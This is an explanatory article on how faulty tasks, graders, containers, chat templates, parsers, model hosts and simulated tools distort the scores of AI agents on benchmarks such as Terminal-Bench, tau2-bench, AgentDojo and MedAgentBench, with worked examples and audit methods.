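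In a second audit in 2026, OpenAI judged about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the test of long programming tasks, to be broken. The audit covered the full public set rather than only tasks that models often failed, but it does not show how many of these roughly 220 tasks a given model would pass after repair. Nobody has independently checked the audit, and OpenAI has a stake in the result because its own models are evaluated on these tests. The two reviews of τ-Bench Airline disagreed on nine of 50 tasks, so another team could well find a somewhat different share.

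ScienceAgentBench shows that flawed tasks can lower scores only slightly. Its team confirmed faults in 12 of the 102 tasks and released a repaired version. Tu and colleagues report that on the repaired version, the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 6.5% to 8.2%, and that of the larger Qwen3-32B rose from 14.7% to 15.0%. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B lost 1.9 points on a related measure, because the old grader had scored it too high. These models are weak on this test, and a stronger one might gain more.

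### Automated audits with BenchGuard

Reading hundreds of tasks by hand is slow, so Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which has language models do a first pass. For each task, it puts the instructions, the reference solution, the grader's code and a description of the environment into one prompt. The model works out what output the task requires, then checks whether the reference solution produces it, whether the grader tests for it, whether the instructions omit or contradict something, and whether the environment supports the task. Findings that one fix would resolve count as one.

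Each finding cites the conflicting lines and includes a severity rating and the model's own estimate of how likely the fault is real. Tu and colleagues warn that these estimates are not calibrated, so a stated 90% does not mean nine in ten such findings are correct.

BenchGuard sorts faults into four categories with 14 subcategories. The table groups the confirmed faults in ScienceAgentBench and the issues experts had found in BIXBench by category.

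| Category | Typical faults | ScienceAgentBench | BIXBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Missing information, contradictions, impossible requirements | 7 | 21 |
| Reference solution | Wrong method, wrong data, wrong output format | 4 | 3 |
| Grader | Wrong check, wrong tolerance, valid formats rejected | 1 | 0 |
| Environment | Missing packages, wrong paths, too few resources | 0 | 0 |

Under BenchGuard's prompt, the model should attribute a fault to the instructions if it could lie in either the instructions or the reference. The single grader fault in ScienceAgentBench is clear. The instructions required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as text, but the grader searched the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet".

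Tu and colleagues tested BenchGuard with five models. On ScienceAgentBench, four of them each identified seven of the 12 confirmed faults exactly, and Claude Opus 4.6 identified ten. The 12 faults came from BenchGuard's own audit, so the list would leave out any fault that every model overlooked, and these results are not true hit rates.

BIXBench is a fairer test, because experts had revised 17 of the 50 audited tasks without BenchGuard's help. Opus 4.6 was again the best single model, identifying 13 of the 24 issues (54%). All five models together identified 20 (83%) and came close on three more. A language model matched the findings to the issues, and the total was 19 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers checked the exact matches behind the 83% by hand and found no mistakes.

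Pooling five models produces a large number of findings. Tu and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, since a finding that the experts missed may still be right, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The models produced 383 findings on BIXBench, of which 111 at least partly matched an expert's issue. The researchers sorted the other 272 and judged 24 to be strong candidates for real faults. These 24 included duplicates and covered five distinct problems. One was a reference solution that silently dropped two samples, which all five models flagged and the experts missed. The remaining 248 findings, 65% of the total, pointed to nothing that would clearly change a score.

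The number of findings on a task is a weak indicator of whether the task is flawed. The published match rates imply about 163 findings on the 17 tasks that the experts had revised and about 220 on the 33 they had left alone, or 9.6 per revised task and 6.7 per unrevised task.

The BIXBench audit cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes, and the researchers needed less than an hour to sort the unmatched findings. Because the audit is cheap and its findings are quick to sort, false alarms are tolerable as long as a person reads the cited lines before changing or dropping a task. A repair can also introduce a new error, so Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve each one.

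### Why stronger agents expose more faults

BenchGuard found more faults in ScienceAgentBench when it also received programs that agents had written for the tasks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each went from seven exact matches to ten. An agent's program may solve a task in a way the task's author never considered, and so reach parts of the grader that the reference solution does not. For example, an overly strict comparison may show up only when an agent submits correct results in a different order. Short summaries of the agents' work were much less useful. When Tu and colleagues added them on BIXBench, Gemini 3.0 Flash improved, but Opus 4.6 fell from 13 exact matches to eight.

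The same mechanism hides many grader faults while agents are weak. An agent that never produces a correct solution fails whether or not the grader would have accepted one. Let *c* be the probability that an agent produces a correct solution, and *f* the share of correct solutions that the grader wrongly rejects. If the grader never accepts a wrong solution, the agent passes with probability *c*(1 − *f*) and has a correct solution rejected with probability *cf*. The share of the agent's failures caused by the grader is then *cf* / (1 − *c*(1 − *f*)).

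A grader that passed its checks with last year's models needs new checks when a much stronger model arrives, because the grader's errors can account for a larger share of the stronger model's failures. Suppose the grader rejects one correct solution in ten. An agent that solves 20% of tasks passes 18%, and the grader causes only about 2% of its failures. An agent that solves 90% passes 81%, and the grader causes 47% of its failures. An evaluator who reads 20 failed runs by the weaker agent will probably find no sign of the fault, but 20 failed runs by the stronger agent should include about nine correct solutions that the grader rejected. METR likewise observes that many tests reach a ceiling once the only unsolved tasks left are broken, unfair or mislabelled.

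The calculation assumes that *f* is the same for both agents. It may be higher for the stronger agent, which is more likely to find a solution that the task's author did not foresee. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-Bench, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the author had planned. The grader recorded a failure.

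## Checking the machine, the message format and the model's hosting

Even when the task and grader are sound, a capable model can fail because the machine runs out of memory or because software garbles the messages between the model and the scaffold. Such faults often affect many tasks at once. Looking for them takes fairly little compute, because most of the checks need either no model or only short requests to one.

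### Traces of a faulty machine

An agent usually acts inside a *container*, an isolated set-up with its own files and a limited share of a computer's memory and processors. Faults in the container leave traces that an evaluator can search for. Someone still has to read the matches, because an agent's own mistakes can produce nearly all of the same traces.

| Fault | Trace in the transcript | How an agent can cause the same trace |
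|---|---|---|
| Memory limit | A command ends with "Killed" or exit code 137, or the run stops without an answer | Loading a huge file that it could have read in pieces |
| Time limit | The run stops in the middle of a command | Starting a program that never ends |
| Missing package | `ModuleNotFoundError` or "command not found" | Misspelling a package name or inventing one |
| Blocked network | A download hangs, or the system can't find the server | Mistyping the address |
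| State left by an earlier run | Files or database records that the agent did not create | Forgetting that it created them |
| Changed website | A button or page that the task mentions is absent, or the agent does the job and still fails | Looking on the wrong page |

On Linux, exit code 137 means that the system killed a process by force, and in a container this is usually because the process exceeded the memory limit. State left over from an earlier run is harder to notice, since an agent may build on a file it finds. The evaluator can list the files and records before each run and compare them with a fresh copy, or run the tasks in a different order and see whether the results change.

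### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) has the best measurement of how memory limits affect a score. Anthropic had noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's machines reserved that amount and killed the container if it used more. If the recommendation was 4 GB, a program that briefly needed 4.2 GB ended the run. The leaderboard used a different hosting service, which allowed such spikes.

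Anthropic then ran the test under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks each time. It published error rates for three of them:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommendation | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | About +2 points, within noise (p = 0.40) |
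| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Extra memory, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. It had little effect on the score because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. In those runs, the agent had hit the memory limit while pursuing an approach that was not leading to a solution.

Above that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had passed, more than 2 points of the gain must have come from runs that had not been counted as crashes. Anthropic attributes this to new strategies that plenty of memory makes possible, such as installing large packages, starting memory-intensive programs and running test suites that would not otherwise fit.

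The task `bn-fit-modify`, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a kind of statistical model), illustrates this. Some models begin by installing Python's standard data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch using only what comes with Python, and they succeed under either limit. A tight limit therefore rewards economical programming, while a loose one also lets heavyweight methods succeed, so the two limits test different things, both of them reasonable.

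Part of the gain above three times the recommendation may still come from removing faults. The system sometimes kills one program inside a container without stopping the container. Such a run might not count as an infrastructure error, even though the agent lost its work.

Anthropic recommends setting two values for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit, and choosing the limit so that scores at the two values differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. The rule is weak when there are few runs, because noise then hides even a large difference and almost any limit passes. An evaluator should therefore decide beforehand what difference would matter. To detect a 3-point difference reliably at a pass rate near 50%, they would need roughly 4,400 independent runs per setting, or somewhat fewer if they compare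 results task by task.

The right multiple of memory also varies between tests. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because fixing bugs needs less memory. Anthropic saw effects in the same direction with several of its own models but did not rigorously test other developers' models. It advises readers to distrust leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless the entries used matching, documented set-ups.

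### Runs that crash or run out of time

Evaluators have to decide which crashes count against the agent. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of making programs run faster, excludes runs interrupted by an outage but scores runs in which the agent exhausted the memory. This suits a test of efficiency, but in a test of statistical knowledge, the same out-of-memory crash (exit code 137) might be a good reason to raise the memory limit and rerun the task.

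Dropping crashed runs can bias an agent's score. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 runs and 6 runs crash. Its score is 50% if the crashes count as failures and 53% if the evaluator drops them. If the crashed runs would have failed anyway, as was true of most in Anthropic's experiment, 53% is too high. The evaluator can check by repeating only those six runs with enough memory.

The choice matters more when crashes are common. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench results, filtered out roughly 27% of trials because of infrastructure failures such as crashed containers, interrupted model services and failed logins. If half of the remaining 73% passed, the pass rate over all trials could be anywhere from 36.5% to 63.5%, depending on how many of the filtered trials would have passed. Filtering is harmless only if the failures are random, but memory failures are most common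 among agents that use a lot of memory.

Timeouts are harder to interpret than crashes. *Benchmarks as Software* found that the weakest agents ran out of time more often than they submitted a wrong answer. It also graded the work the agents had left when time ran out, and 11.8% of those runs passed. In the runs that passed, the agent may have finished the work and still been checking it. A harness that automatically fails every timeout would miss those passes.

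Transluce investigated a case in which timeouts reversed the expected order of two models. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench in the same scaffold. It timed out in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older model. Transluce used its Docent tool to find tasks on which the newer model did worse and compare its failed runs with the older model's successful ones. The summary attributes the gap to timeouts rather than performance. That is fair if the evaluator wants to know what the model can do with enough time, but a model that thinks for longer than the task allows is less useful to someone with a deadline.

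To interpret a timeout, the evaluator should split the run's duration into time spent waiting for the model's host, generating text and running tools. A timeout caused by a slow host is not evidence of model weakness. Anthropic noticed that its pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its model service was slower when traffic was heavy, though it did not measure the effect.

Terminal-Bench's developers changed its limits in version 4.0, following Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now allows the agent eight hours, and leading models rarely or never reach that limit. This method favours generous limits. On version 2.0, scores were still rising above three times the recommended resources, so a limit with no effect on scores would have to be higher than that. Version 4.0 therefore mainly tests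 what an agent can do with plenty of time and memory, and is less informative about how sparingly the agent uses them. The person who devised the method at Anthropic also ran the calibration for Terminal-Bench, so independent researchers have yet to confirm the method.

Most of the errors that remain in version 4.0 are refusals and replies that exceed the maximum length. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes hit limits on both time and reply length. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The developers had not switched on a setting that lets Sonnet 5 write longer replies, so the set-up may have caused some of these failures.

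Evaluators can tell from the version number what to do with old results. If the first number changes, they must run the agents again, because the tasks or resources have changed. If the second changes, they only need to regrade saved runs. If the third changes, the old results still stand.

### Missing packages and changed websites

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the figures behind Transluce's gain of about 10% from installing missing packages. They used Docent to find that agents on InterCode, a test that includes hacking exercises, kept trying to use packages that the container lacked. After the researchers installed those packages, the success rate of GPT-4o, now an old model, rose from 68.6% to 78%. That is a gain of 9.4 percentage points, or about 30% fewer failures.

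A missing package does the most damage when the agent has no internet access and cannot install it. With access, a capable agent usually loses only a little time. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends stating the versions of tools and packages in the prompt, so that an agent need not discover them through errors. It also recommends monitoring outside services and stopping the evaluation when one fails. In WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, the sites' rate limits had kept agents from completing tasks.

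OSWorld tests agents that operate a desktop computer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. Some sites had new addresses or functions. Others had new layouts, but the grader still looked for parts of the page by their old labels in the page's code. For example, if an agent has to select the cheapest flight and the grader looks for the selection in a box called `selected-fare`, it will find nothing once the airline renames that box, even if the agent chose correctly.

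The researchers report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points in the Chrome section. The 13 broken tasks make up 28.3% of the section's 46, so the loss would be that large only if UI-TARS passed practically all of them after repair. The figure is better read as an upper limit. The effect on the overall OSWorld score is much smaller, since the test also covers other applications.

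Even a well-resourced developer may fail to get every environment working. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, infrastructure problems meant that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini.

### Chat templates

The scaffold stores a conversation as a list of messages, but a language model reads and writes one continuous text. A *chat template*, a small program supplied with the model, turns the list into text and adds special markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. After the model replies, a *parser* extracts any tool calls.

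Developers of closed models handle both steps on their own servers. Anyone can download and run an open model, but whoever hosts it has to set up these steps correctly, usually with an *inference engine* such as vLLM or SGLang. The software developer Simon Willison observes that tool calling is particularly vulnerable to differences between hosts, because models learn specific conventions for it in training.

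vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of debugging Kimi K2, shows how badly this can go wrong. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed Kimi K2, had published a set of test requests that produced 1,286 tool calls on its own service, all of them valid. When the engineer ran the model on vLLM, the requests produced 248 calls, of which 218 were valid. The model itself was the same, and two faults in the template accounted for most of the missing calls.

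The more serious fault left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the options that the template listed by name. The option that adds this marker was not on the list, so vLLM dropped it without an error. If a user asked for the weather in Oslo, the prompt ended right after the question. Nothing showed the model that its turn had begun, so it continued the conversation as plain text, perhaps by adding to the question, instead of calling the weather tool. In a transcript, this looks like a model that doesn't understand it should use tools.

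The other template fault appeared only after an earlier tool call, so a test with a single question and a single call would have missed it. A message that contains a tool call often has no other text, and the scaffold stores the missing text as an empty string. vLLM converted the empty string into a list with one empty item, and the template copied that list into the prompt. The model's previous turn then contained `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]` where there should have been no text.

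*ToolFailBench* (2026), a study of how agents misuse tools, excluded one of its 22 models because either the chat template or the step that turns tokens back into text produced invalid output. Excluding it was right, since a score of zero would not have measured the model's ability.

### Parsers that reject valid calls

The vLLM engineer also found that vLLM's parser was too strict. Kimi K2 labels each call with an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, and the parser took the tool's name from the part after the dot. Sometimes the model wrote `search:2` instead, usually because the conversation contained older calls with identifiers in that form. The parser failed without the dot and discarded the whole call, even though the tool name and arguments were correct. Moonshot's own service avoids this by renaming old identifiers before passing them to the model.

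A parser can also be written for the wrong model. In *IntentKV* (2026), a study of making agents cheaper to run, GLM-4-9B-Chat produced garbage because SGLang's parser was written for a later GLM release with a different format. A suitable parser would have taken 100 to 150 lines of code plus changes to the template. *IntentKV* also reports no tool calls from Mistral-Small-3.2 under three different prompts. A count of zero is a reason to check the template and parser before judging the model, because changing the prompt can't fix either.

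The same model can produce different results even on the same engine. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) explains that when a request requires a tool call, vLLM can restrict the model's output to text that fits the tool's schema. When the model can choose whether to call a tool, success may depend on the parser. An evaluator comparing models should therefore keep these settings constant and publish them with the parser's version.

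Models still make some bad calls after the message path works. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), agents act by writing short programs in a language called SPELL. Sending the programs as tool calls reduced stray template marks, but some models still wrote programs that SPELL could not run. Qwen3.6 Plus, for example, used the command `println`, which exists in other languages but not in SPELL. No parser should accept that call, but the error could be due to either the model's weakness or the unfamiliar language.

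### Replies that stop too early

Each request sets a maximum length for the reply, and a host may impose a lower one. If an agent is writing a long program to a file, the limit can cut off its tool call in the middle of the code. The parser receives something like `{"path": "solve.py", "content": "import csv` with no closing quotation mark or bracket, and rejects it as invalid. If the agent sees only "invalid JSON", it will probably send the same long call and have it cut off again. The host's response normally includes a reason for stopping, which is `length` when the reply reached the limit.

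Token limits are more likely to cut off models that reason at length before acting. *ToolFailBench* allowed all models, including reasoning models, 1,024 tokens per reply. A model that uses them all on reasoning can't write the tool call, and the missing call can be mistaken for a decision not to use the tool. Epoch AI found that SiliconFlow, Friendli and Cerebras cut off replies below the limits they advertised. Some hosts' limits were too low for gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model. It needs a limit above 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

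### Reasoning dropped between turns

Many current models write out their reasoning before each tool call, and some rely on having it in later turns. Most scaffolds use OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which has no standard place for sending the reasoning back, so they return only the calls and their results.

Suppose a customer wants to change two flights. The agent looks up both bookings, concludes that the customer can't change the first ticket but can cancel it for a credit, and then calls a tool to check the second. On the next turn, it receives both bookings but not its conclusion about the first, so it has to work out the rule again and may get it wrong. If it does, the agent will seem to contradict itself unless the evaluator compares the text the model wrote with the text it later received.

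MiniMax (2025), another Chinese developer of open models, measured the effect on its M2 model:

| Test | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

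The loss ranges from 2 to 23 points, so no single correction would suit every test. It may be small on SWE-bench Verified because an agent that edits code can reread much of its progress in the files. In customer service, the agent's understanding of the rules exists only in the conversation.

MiniMax reports these figures for its own model without the number of runs or the margin of error, and it recommends its own service for getting the better results. The model also works best when it can see its earlier reasoning. Still, the 23-point difference on τ²-bench is larger than the gap between good and mediocre models on many leaderboards. An evaluator can reproduce the comparison by running the same tasks with and without the model's earlier reasoning.

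### The same model from different hosts

Moonshot AI's public *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 fixed requests to each host and compares the replies with those of Moonshot's own service. It measures the share of tool calls that fit the tool's schema, and how closely the host agrees with Moonshot on when to call a tool. The second measure, *trigger similarity*, combines precision and recall into one number. Because replies vary at random, Moonshot's service scored only about 84% when compared with itself, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. The table shows some results for Kimi K2 0905 from November 2025.

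| Host or engine | Tool calls | Valid calls | Share valid | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | (reference) |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

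If 28% of calls are invalid, as at Together, a run of ten calls has about a 4% chance that all of them are valid (0.72^10 = 0.037). Agents can often repeat a rejected call, but their runs will take longer and hit limits more often.

The share of valid calls can also be misleadingly high. In *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, a thread on Groq's support forum, a user posted a failed call in which the model had written the opening marker twice, used the Spanish word "función" instead of "functions", and named the tool `check_check_availability`. Groq returned an error. A staff member replied that Groq now detected such failures more aggressively and that users could retry them. Moonshot's count of tool calls leaves out any call that ends as an error. If Groq handled failed calls this way during the test, its 100% score may partly reflect their omission. An evaluator who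 counts rejected calls has to include these errors, as well as replies in which a call appeared as ordinary text.

After the repairs to the template, many of the calls that vLLM rejected were the model's mistake, because they were for tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this mistake with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model's output to the tools on offer and so explains Moonshot's 100%. vLLM had no such component, so its 76% may be closer to the model's unaided behaviour. An evaluator who tests Kimi K2 through Moonshot's service should report that the service corrects the model.

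Broader tests also show differences between hosts. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through various hosts. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives GLM-4.6's scores as around 80% at the best hosts and below 40% at the worst, figures read from Epoch AI's chart. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and scored those that still failed as wrong answers, so the gap reflects overloaded servers and empty replies as well as worse answers. It does not count errors this way in its own published results. It also found that hosts served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than older models, which matters because evaluators are in the greatest hurry to test new models.

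In one of Epoch AI's cases, OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, failed to pass the requested reasoning effort to Amazon Bedrock, and gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Identical scores across effort levels are therefore a warning sign that the setting may not be reaching the model.

In 2026, Moonshot released a broader successor with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many odd scores came from wrong *decoding settings*, which control how randomly the model picks each word. The new check first confirms that the host enforces the right settings. It then runs five tests, including image tasks, tool calls, software tasks and a mathematics test whose very long answers can expose memory faults. The procedure takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

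MiniMax publishes a similar verifier. In January 2026, nine of ten other deployments of its M2.1 model closely matched its own service on when to call tools, with a trigger similarity above 97%. On the tenth, GMICloud, about one request in six failed even with up to ten attempts, and 55.5% of replies ended in a tool call, compared with 83.3% on MiniMax's service. In February, all six alternative routes to M2.5 scored above 98%. The verifier's later results, up to June 2026, cover only MiniMax's own service. A host's results with one model are therefore weak evidence of how well it will serve the next.

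MiniMax also checks whether the host has reordered a tool's arguments. Some hosts sort them alphabetically, so that a flight tool's `origin`, `destination`, `date` becomes `date`, `destination`, `origin`. JSON software would not flag this, because the order makes no difference to a program, but MiniMax says that the change can impair the model's understanding of complex tools.

Another of its checks catches replies that stop after the reasoning, without an answer or a tool call. EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of the tool, calls this the most common deployment fault. In December 2025 it affected about 0.5% of M2's replies on Google Vertex. At that rate, more than one in five 50-call runs would include at least one such reply.

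Moonshot and MiniMax both sell access to their models and judge other hosts against their own service, so they gain when rivals look unreliable. Whether a call fits its schema is still a matter of fact. But a low trigger similarity shows only that a host behaves differently, so the evaluator has to read some of the replies to see whether it behaves worse.

### Finding the fault in the message path

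The easiest check is to count calls in logs the evaluator already has. For each model and host, the evaluator counts the replies, the calls, and the calls that the parser or host rejected. If the same model has a much higher rejection rate on one host than on another, the model is probably not the cause.

Next, the evaluator compares the model's raw output with the parsed call in perhaps 50 suspect replies. If the raw text contains a clear request and the scaffold received nothing, the parser is at fault. If the raw text is already wrong, the evaluator should look at the exact prompt the model received, with all its markers. The vLLM engineer found the missing marker by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending it to the model as finished text. Most of the failures disappeared, which showed that the fault was in how vLLM used the template. For the subtlest cases, he recommends inspecting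 the sequence of token numbers, since two prompts that look identical on screen can still differ.

To compare hosts, the evaluator sends the same request to each of them. The request should include a system prompt, several tools, an earlier tool call with its result, and a question that clearly requires another call. Without the earlier call, the fault with the empty text would never appear. Replies vary at random, so the evaluator should send the request to each host many times. If the developer's own service makes the right call in 97 of 100 attempts and another host does so in 70, the other host is very probably at fault. Evaluators who avoid the developer's service to keep a test private can use an invented request that contains nothing from the test.

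### Running a scripted agent

A *scripted agent* replaces the model with a fixed list of tool calls that should solve the task, so the model can't be the cause of any failure. Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend this kind of automatic solver as evidence that a task is set up correctly. It tests more of the setup than running a reference solution directly in the environment, because every call passes through the scaffold, the tools and the container before reaching the grader.

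The evaluator should run the scripted agent through every task under the same limits as the real agents, and with as many containers running at once, because some faults appear only when the machines are busy. If infrastructure errors ruin 5.8% of runs, 100 scripted runs will almost certainly hit at least one error. At an error rate of 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 runs will hit none.

A scripted agent goes straight to the solution, so it uses less memory and time than a real agent and installs only what it needs. In `bn-fit-modify`, a script that does the mathematics in plain Python would pass despite the tight limit that stops other agents during installation. A second script can cover this gap by doing what agents commonly do first, such as installing the usual packages, downloading a file and running the full test suite. Neither script will reveal a tool that reports success without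 doing the work unless the evaluator also checks the state of the environment after each call.

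## Checking that each tool does what it reports

A tool can run without an error, return a clear message and still not have done what the message reports. AgentDojo, a test of whether instructions hidden in data can hijack an agent, includes a simulated calendar. According to the description of its `cancel_calendar_event` tool, a cancelled event no longer appears in the calendar. But the code only changes the event's status, and the tools that list events ignore that status. An agent that cancels a meeting and then lists the day's events will still find the meeting there. It may reasonably conclude that the cancellation failed, and try again or tell the user it could not cancel the meeting.

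The transcript may not reveal that a tool reported success without making the change, since it records the tool's message and not the state of the environment. Audits of tasks and graders can also miss this fault. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared three published audit schemes, including BenchGuard's. None of the 27 categories in these schemes covers it, though an auditor might still notice the fault and file it under another heading.

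### The contract method

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat what the agent can read about a tool as a *contract* and test whether the code fulfils it. In outline, the method has five steps:

1. Write down each claim in the description as a separate clause. A clause can state a condition for the call, a change the tool makes, something it must leave alone, or an argument that affects the result.
2. Start a fresh copy of the environment and save its state.
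3. Call the tool. For each condition, make one call that meets it and one that breaks it. For each argument, make several calls that differ only in that argument.
4. Save the state again and compare the two states with the clauses.
5. If they disagree, read the code to confirm the fault.

Each clause should quote the text it is based on. Otherwise, an evaluator may test the tool against their own assumptions, such as that cancelling a flight always brings a refund. Bellibatlu and colleagues count a defect among their main findings only if the clause is based on text the agent can see, so a programmer's comment in the code is not enough. They assume that the agent can see README files, which is generous, since an agent booking a flight will rarely open the test's README.

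They define six classes of defect:

| Class | What happens | Found in a published test |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success, but the change it describes did not happen | MedAgentBench: all writes to patient records |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool goes ahead although a stated condition is not met | τ²-bench: `refuel_data` adds data to a suspended phone line |
| Ignored argument | Changing an argument that should matter makes no difference to the state | AgentDojo: `reserve_car_rental` does not store the end time |
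| Partial effect | The tool makes some of the changes it describes but not others | AgentDojo: `cancel_calendar_event` leaves the event in the listings |
| Broken invariant | A permitted series of calls leaves the environment in a state that should be impossible | None |
| Incomplete reset | Resetting the environment does not restore its starting state | None |

The absence of incomplete resets says little, because no tool in the four tests they audited has a function for restoring the state.

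Ignored arguments can be hard to notice. AgentDojo's `reserve_car_rental` leaves the end time out of the booking but includes it in the success message, so the transcript looks correct. None of the published tasks calls this tool, so the defect has not affected their scores.

Another AgentDojo tool, `update_scheduled_transaction`, could make a correct agent fail a task. The tool stores the value of its `recurring` argument only if that value is true. Suppose a customer wants to turn a monthly payment into a single one. The agent correctly sends `recurring=False`, and the tool reports that it has updated the transaction, but the payment stays monthly. A grader that checks the account will record a failure. The usual cause of such bugs is a line like `if recurring:` written instead of `if recurring is not None:`. The bug can lower scores only in tasks that turn the setting off. None of the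 four AgentDojo tasks whose reference solutions call the tool does this; they change the amount or the recipient.

### A suspended phone line in τ²-bench

In the telecom part of τ²-bench, the agent helps customers of a phone company. The description of `refuel_data`, a tool that sells extra mobile data, lists the checks the tool makes, including that the line is active. Bellibatlu and colleagues turned this check into a clause requiring the tool to return an error and leave the state unchanged if the line is not active.

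They then called the tool for a customer's own suspended line and asked for 40 GB. The tool returned a success message, raised the line's extra data from 0 to 40 GB, and added a new draft bill for $80 to the customer's account. The code for the check was still in the file, but someone had commented it out.

This fault can raise scores. An agent that overlooks the suspension and sells the customer data should get an error, but here it gets the result that the grader counts as correct. To test whether the grader detects this, Bellibatlu and colleagues took the 1,120 tasks whose reference solution calls `refuel_data` and added steps to each solution that suspend the line before the purchase and reactivate it afterwards. All 1,120 altered solutions passed with the published tool, and all failed with the repaired one.

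Without the reactivation, the repair changed the verdict on only 312 tasks. The other 808 failed with either version of the tool because suspending the line violated another requirement.

The researchers built all 1,120 sequences to trigger the defect, so that figure doesn't measure how many tasks the defect affects. The sequences were also fixed in advance, whereas a real agent that received an error could reactivate the line and try again. None of the original reference solutions buys data for an inactive line. The 1,120 tasks also come from a file of 2,285 generated tasks, while the published results for τ²-bench use a subset of roughly 114. The experiment shows that the grader can reward the wrong action, but it gives no reason to think that any published score is much too high. Evaluators can check their own results by searching the transcripts for data purchases on lines that were inactive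 at the time.

### Medical records that never change

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) has 300 tasks in which an agent works with simulated patient records. Half only require looking something up, and the other half require a change, such as recording a blood pressure or ordering a drug. The agent reads records with GET requests and makes changes with POST requests, following FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data.

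The server that holds the records takes about 90 seconds to start. To avoid restarting it for every task, Jiang and colleagues send it only GET requests. When the agent sends a POST request, the software checks that the content is valid JSON and replies that it has accepted and executed the request, but never sends it to the server. The paper explains this shortcut, but the agent's prompt and tool definitions do not.

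Suppose the agent has to check a patient's potassium and order a supplement if it is low. The instructions call for 10 mEq (a unit of dose) for every 0.1 below the threshold, so if the threshold is 3.5 and the patient's level is 3.2, the correct order is 30 mEq. The agent sends this order, receives the success message and finishes, but the order is not in the patient's record. The grader does not detect this because it checks the content of the request in the transcript, not the record.

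For most agents, this fault probably affects what the score means more than the score itself. Jiang and colleagues report success rates between 0% and 71.33% on the tasks that require a change, for 12 models that are all now old. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that these rates measure whether the agent sent the expected request, not whether any record changed. Sending the expected request is still a useful skill to measure, but a hospital could easily take "action success rate" to mean completed actions.

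The fault can also move individual results in either direction. A request might pass here even though a real server would reject it for a reason that the grader does not check. An agent that looks for its order in the record will not find it, and may send the order again, which would be a double dose in a real hospital, or use up the eight rounds that each task allows. The agent would then fail because it checked its work. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim that the fault changed any particular published score.

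The simplest fix is to make the message accurate, for example by adding that the request was not carried out. Anyone who rewords the message must also check the grader, because it counts a request only if the words "POST request accepted" follow it. A new message without those words would make every change fail.

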